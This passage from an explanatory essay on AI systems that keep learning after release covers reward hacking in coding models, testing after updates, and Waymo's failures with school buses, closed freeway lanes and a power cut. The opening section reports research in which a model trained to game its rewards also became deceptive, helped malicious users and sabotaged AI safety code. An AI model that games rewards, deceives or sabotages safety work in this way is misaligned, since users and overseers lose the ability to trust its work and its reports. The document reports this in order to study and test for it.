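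Few companies would knowingly train a model on insecure code, as these experiments did. Reward gaming is a more realistic route to the same result. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it in coding environments from Anthropic's real training runs where those cheats worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also became more willing to deceive and to cooperate with malicious users. When the researchers asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases.

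After ordinary safety training on chat conversations, the model behaved well in tests resembling chats but still misbehaved in some tasks where it acted as an agent. Telling the model in its training instructions that cheating was acceptable in this setting worked better. It still learned to cheat, but the bad behaviour mostly did not spread. This agrees with Betley's result for the security class, where permission also changed what the model seemed to learn from the same act.

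Cursor has reported no such spread in Composer, and the tricks it documented were fairly mild. Anthropic's experiment also made cheating more likely by describing the cheats in advance. But both companies trained models on real coding work, and both models learned to exploit faults in the reward. Fixing the reward removes the incentive to cheat, but the model may keep some of what it learned. A coding benchmark might show that Composer's edits had recovered after a fix, but not whether the episode had changed how the model handled a user's private data.

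### What to test again after an update

A developer should first test the skill the update was meant to improve and the older skills it might have damaged through catastrophic forgetting. Cursor's regression tests do this for coding. Given the GPT-4o update and Betley's experiments, the developer also has to test whether the model is honest and treats users well on subjects the training didn't cover. If the system both answers questions and acts as an agent, it needs tests in both settings, since a good result in one may not carry over to the other.

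At least some of these tests must use a measure independent of the reward. For a chatbot that learns from ratings, testers could ask about a plan with a known flaw and check whether the reply mentions the flaw, even if the user would prefer praise. For a coding agent that learns from accepted edits, security specialists could examine a sample of the edits that users kept.

The developer should also repeat its security tests after an update, because the update changes parameters that help the model resist planted instructions. An attack rate measured on last week's version is only indirect evidence about this week's. Monitors and filters need testing with the new model too, because their developers may have tuned them to the old model's mistakes, and the new model may make different ones.

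Comparing each version only with the one before can miss a slow decline. Suppose every update lowers honesty by 0.1 percentage points, too little for a test suite to distinguish from noise. After 100 updates, or about three weeks with a new version every five hours, honesty would have fallen by 10 points. Comparing new versions with a fixed older one would reveal the decline.

Some tests take too long to repeat in every five-hour cycle. To be 95% confident that a serious failure occurs less than once in 1,000 cases, a developer needs about 3,000 tests without a failure. If a person spends two minutes on each, that is 100 hours of work, so finishing within one cycle would take 20 people working without a break. Automated graders are faster, but they may share the model's faults. A practical compromise is to run quick tests on every version, release each one to a small group of users first,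 and do the slower human tests at fixed intervals. More thorough testing before release would be sensible whenever the reward or the source of the feedback changes, because the model may then start to learn something new and unwanted.

A system could pass every test of its current skills and still learn the wrong lesson from future users. *Beyond Static Intelligence* (Asawa, 2026) describes Continual Learning Bench, which separates what a model can do at the start from how much it improves with experience, then checks whether the improvement survives a change in its environment. For medical devices, the FDA's plans for approved updates deal with the same problem by fixing in advance what may change and which tests each version must pass.

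Developers also need to keep an earlier version to restore, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. This is simple when all users share one model. If an agent learned separately at each of 1,000 companies, the developer would have 1,000 versions to test, and a fault might appear in only a few of them. Restoring an old version would also erase anything useful the agent had learned since, unless the developer had kept a record of what it learned from each update.

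## Waymo's cars in situations they were not prepared for

Cursor and OpenAI could undo a bad update before it did much physical harm, but Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, updates software that controls cars in traffic. The software is a specialist, since it only drives, and only in areas that Waymo has mapped and approved. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the company operates in 15 US cities. Waymo uses the fleet's experience to improve later versions, so its cars show how much a specialist can improve by learning after release.

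### How the fleet learns

A Waymo car does not retrain itself as it drives. Waymo pools what its cars record and gives them all the same new version, much as Cursor did with its users' reactions. In December 2025 the company described the process roughly as follows:

1. Software called a critic searches recorded drives for poor decisions.
2. Waymo generates better decisions for those scenes and trains on them.
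3. A simulator runs the new version through the same scenes and variations on them.
4. If the version passes a safety review, Waymo releases it to the cars in stages.

The simulator matters most for events the cars have rarely recorded. In February 2026, Waymo announced a generator, built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, that produces artificial camera and laser readings of scenes such as a tornado.

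Waymo also uses its own large driving model, part of which comes from a general model. One component quickly combines camera, laser and radar readings. Another is a vision-language model, which handles images and text together. Waymo trained it using Google's Gemini and fine-tuned it on driving, so that general knowledge could help with unusual scenes such as a burning vehicle ahead. A third component uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and to plan a path. The full model is too large to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller models to imitate it.

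### The average record

Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026 and had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. The table gives injury crashes per million miles.

| Area | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All areas | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
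| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

Waymo's own crash rate varies much less between cities than the human benchmark does, so the size of the reduction depends heavily on how Waymo estimates human crashes. It starts with police reports and mileage from the same counties, then gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the human figure because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74%.

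The comparison is with all human drivers, including drunk ones. Waymo agrees that a comparison with sober drivers would be valuable but says the mileage data do not exist. Its cars had 95% fewer serious-injury crashes, about 3 compared with the 58 expected from the benchmark. Deaths are too rare for a reliable comparison, since only about 3 would be expected over this distance at the usual American rate.

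Waymo made the comparison itself, though it has published the method in peer-reviewed papers and lets anyone download the data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent research body, separately studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), the study found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than for human drivers across four cities, but a higher rate than human drivers' in Austin. Waymo had only recently begun driving there, and the study counted more than injury crashes, so the result does not contradict the table. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts also have reservations because the cars use only urban roads mapped in advance.

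The human benchmark also excludes freeways, so the 82% is not evidence that Waymo drives well on them.

### Stopped school buses

When an American school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, drivers must stop and wait until the lights go off and the arm folds back. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began to stop or slow for such buses and then drive past while the signals were still on.

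The cause was a software update dated 20 August, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. The software already had a feature to keep cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and that feature had not caused this problem before. The update changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a waiting car was in the bus's way and moved the car on.

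Waymo traced the first known case to 22 September. Media reports prompted NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo's engineers found the fault that month, and the company installed a correction in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. By then the cars had received 12 citations linked to the fault but had caused no collisions.

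In a letter quoted by GovTech, the Austin school district described a Waymo car passing a bus while a student was still in the road, and wrote that Waymo's updates were "clearly not working as intended". Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo considered its fixes sufficient and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service.

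The problem returned, at least once from a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, is examining a case in Austin on 12 January 2026, described in its *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car stopped correctly and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus. The November correction could not have prevented this, because it concerned how the software ranked its priorities, not what a remote worker told it.

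In November 2026, NHTSA began reviewing whether the correction had been adequate. It said that most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo finished installing the correction, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The correction may still have reduced the rate of incidents, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, and the later period may be much longer, with more cars on the road. Outsiders cannot compare the rates before and after the correction because the total number of incidents is not public. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

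### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across a large part of the city. Waymo's software was programmed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but the cars sometimes sent a request to a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo said afterwards that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a surge in these requests had left some cars waiting a long time for an answer. Stationary cars added to the congestion, and Waymo suspended the service until the next day.

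A single dark traffic signal is ordinary, but here a large number of cars met dark signals at the same time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of 1,000 cars asks for help once an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds. Answering them keeps about 8 workers busy. If a power cut makes each car ask 20 times an hour, the company needs about 167 workers. A company that had planned for the average would have far too few, even if every worker and every car performed correctly.

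Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they could cross junctions where the traffic lights were out with less hesitation. It also said it would revise the confirmation procedure. Only another large power cut would test these changes properly.

Waymo's software later had trouble at junctions where people direct traffic by hand, as police often do when signals fail. Waymo issued a recall over this problem in November 2026, after a collision. The car had obeyed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked the officer from view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had finished updating the cars on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

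### Closed freeway lanes

Roadworks are common, but each one changes the rules on a stretch of road for a night. A line of cones can close a lane that the map and the painted markings still show as open. Roadworks are harder to handle on freeways because traffic is fast and stopping suddenly is also dangerous.

The spring events in the table come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The autumn events come from Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, and Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*.

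| Date in 2026 | What the cars did | What Waymo changed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six events in Phoenix, drove past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction | Restricted freeway driving again, updated the software in June and began to resume on 25 June |
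| 1 October to 6 November | Eight incidents in closed lanes | Updated the software on 6 November |
| 9 November | Three cars entered lanes closed off with cones | Withdrew from freeways nationwide after California's ban |

The June update was supposed to make the cars better at recognising construction zones, give those zones priority over other hazards and slow the cars down when they might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote workers to help, but these changes were not enough.

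The day after the November closures, a Waymo drove briefly onto the shoulder of another freeway, trying to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The California Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from the state's freeways from 11 November. It cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the new incidents had followed earlier restrictions and corrections, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets as well. The halt in California was the second there in 2026 (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events. At the end of November it was still working on a permanent remedy.

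Phil Koopman, an engineer who specialises in the safety of self-driving cars, had already criticised the company's approach in June. He noted in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* that the seven events in May came after Waymo had responded to those in April. The filing supports his criticism. The April response included better information about closures, but in May the cars drove through gaps in a line of cones. Waymo seems to have corrected particular ways of entering a closed lane but not the general problem, much as KataGo learned to handle particular rings.

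### Why the average hides these failures

None of the reported school-bus or closed-lane events was a crash, so none of them affects the 82% figure. Even if some had been, the average would hardly have changed. Let $q$ be the share of miles driven in a rare setting, $r_0$ the crash rate elsewhere and $r_1$ the rate in that setting. The overall rate is

$$r=(1-q)\,r_0+q\,r_1.$$

Suppose that one mile in 100,000 is in the rare setting and that Waymo's cars crash there 100 times as often as the human benchmark, or 377 times per million miles. With $r_0=0.67$, the overall rate rises only to about 0.674, which is still 82% below the benchmark. Passengers on ordinary trips can reasonably rely on that average, but a road crew working behind cones needs to know $r_1$. KataGo showed a similar gap between average and worst-case strength, but there an opponent chose the positions, while here nobody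 was trying to make the cars fail.

Because every car runs the same software, such failures can affect many cars at once. Seven cars entered construction lanes on one day in May, and one release in September gave more than 3,000 cars the school-bus fault. Human drivers also pass school buses, as five did in Austin, but no single change makes them all start doing so. Web agents that run on one model have the same weakness. A larger fleet also encounters rare situations more often. A recall in February 2024 covered 444 cars (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024)), and those of November 2026 covered 4,488. In a fleet of that size, a situation that one car encounters once in ten years occurs more than once a day.

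Repairs spread just as widely, because Waymo owns its cars and can update all of them without waiting for customers. The school-bus correction took 12 days to install, faster than any training course could change the habits of 3,000 human drivers. But about eight weeks passed between the first known event and the last installation, and a fast repair has limited value if it fixes only one cause.

Restricting where the cars drive has worked more reliably than retraining them. In April 2026 an empty Waymo detected potentially impassable floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove on. The company responded the same day by keeping its cars away from places and weather with a high risk of such floods, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). A specialist with a well-defined territory can easily stay away from freeways and flood risks, though it then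 serves fewer trips. School buses are much harder to avoid because they stop on ordinary streets.

### Would a broader model have understood the scene?

People who favour general models can argue that these scenes are unfamiliar only to a system trained on nothing but driving. In their view, a general model can also draw on text that explains why school buses flash their lights and warns that people may be standing behind the cones at roadworks.

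Waymo's system is only a partial test of this argument, because the company has not published how much its Gemini-based component influences the car's decisions. Waymo was describing that component, which is meant for such scenes, by December 2025, and most of the freeway failures came later. They do show that adding a general model to a driving system is not enough to prevent such failures.

In many of these failures, the software had recognised the scene. It had detected the floodwater, and it had stopped or slowed for the school buses before moving on. A broader model could still have helped by getting the priorities right, since almost any current language model would say that a car should not pass a bus with its stop arm out. But general knowledge helps only if it is applied to an accurate view of what is in front of the car. The remote worker in Michigan surely knew the rule too, but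 gave the wrong answer about whether the bus's signals were active.

Published tests from 2025 suggest that vision-language models can plan well in rare scenes, but in most of these tests the models did not drive. Poutine, a model with 3 billion parameters, won a Waymo competition based on road recordings of situations that make up less than 0.03% of ordinary driving. Human raters had scored several possible paths for each scene, and a model earned points for proposing a path close to a highly rated one. On the validation scenes, an early version of Poutine scored 8.12 out of 10, compared with 8.13 for the path the recorded car had taken. Because the recording continued unchanged whatever Poutine proposed, the test could not show whether the model would recover from a small mistake or make it worse.

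NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 was tested more fully. It writes a short explanation of what matters in a scene before it plans a path. In results reported in the first version of its paper, from October 2025, it planned up to 12% more accurately on difficult cases than a variant that planned without explaining. In a simulator, where the model's actions did affect what happened next, it had 25% fewer close encounters with other road users. Its developers also used it to drive a real car on city streets. It responded in about a tenth of a second, fast enough for driving, but the trial was far too small to measure crash rates.

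Another 2025 study, DriveBench, tested 12 vision-language models on questions about road scenes, then repeated the test with the pictures damaged or removed. The models often still gave plausible answers, apparently based on what such scenes are usually like. Answering this way would do little harm at a typical junction, but it could be dangerous where cones have closed a lane that is usually open. Models have improved a great deal since, so the study's error rates are probably out of date.

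None of these results rests on anything close to 271 million miles of driving on public roads, so they cannot show that a broader model would drive more safely than Waymo's system. A more useful comparison would use a simulator to recreate the recorded approaches to school buses and closed lanes, then let both kinds of system drive on from there. The scenes would have to include closures that neither system had trained on, because Waymo's software has already had practice with the known ones.
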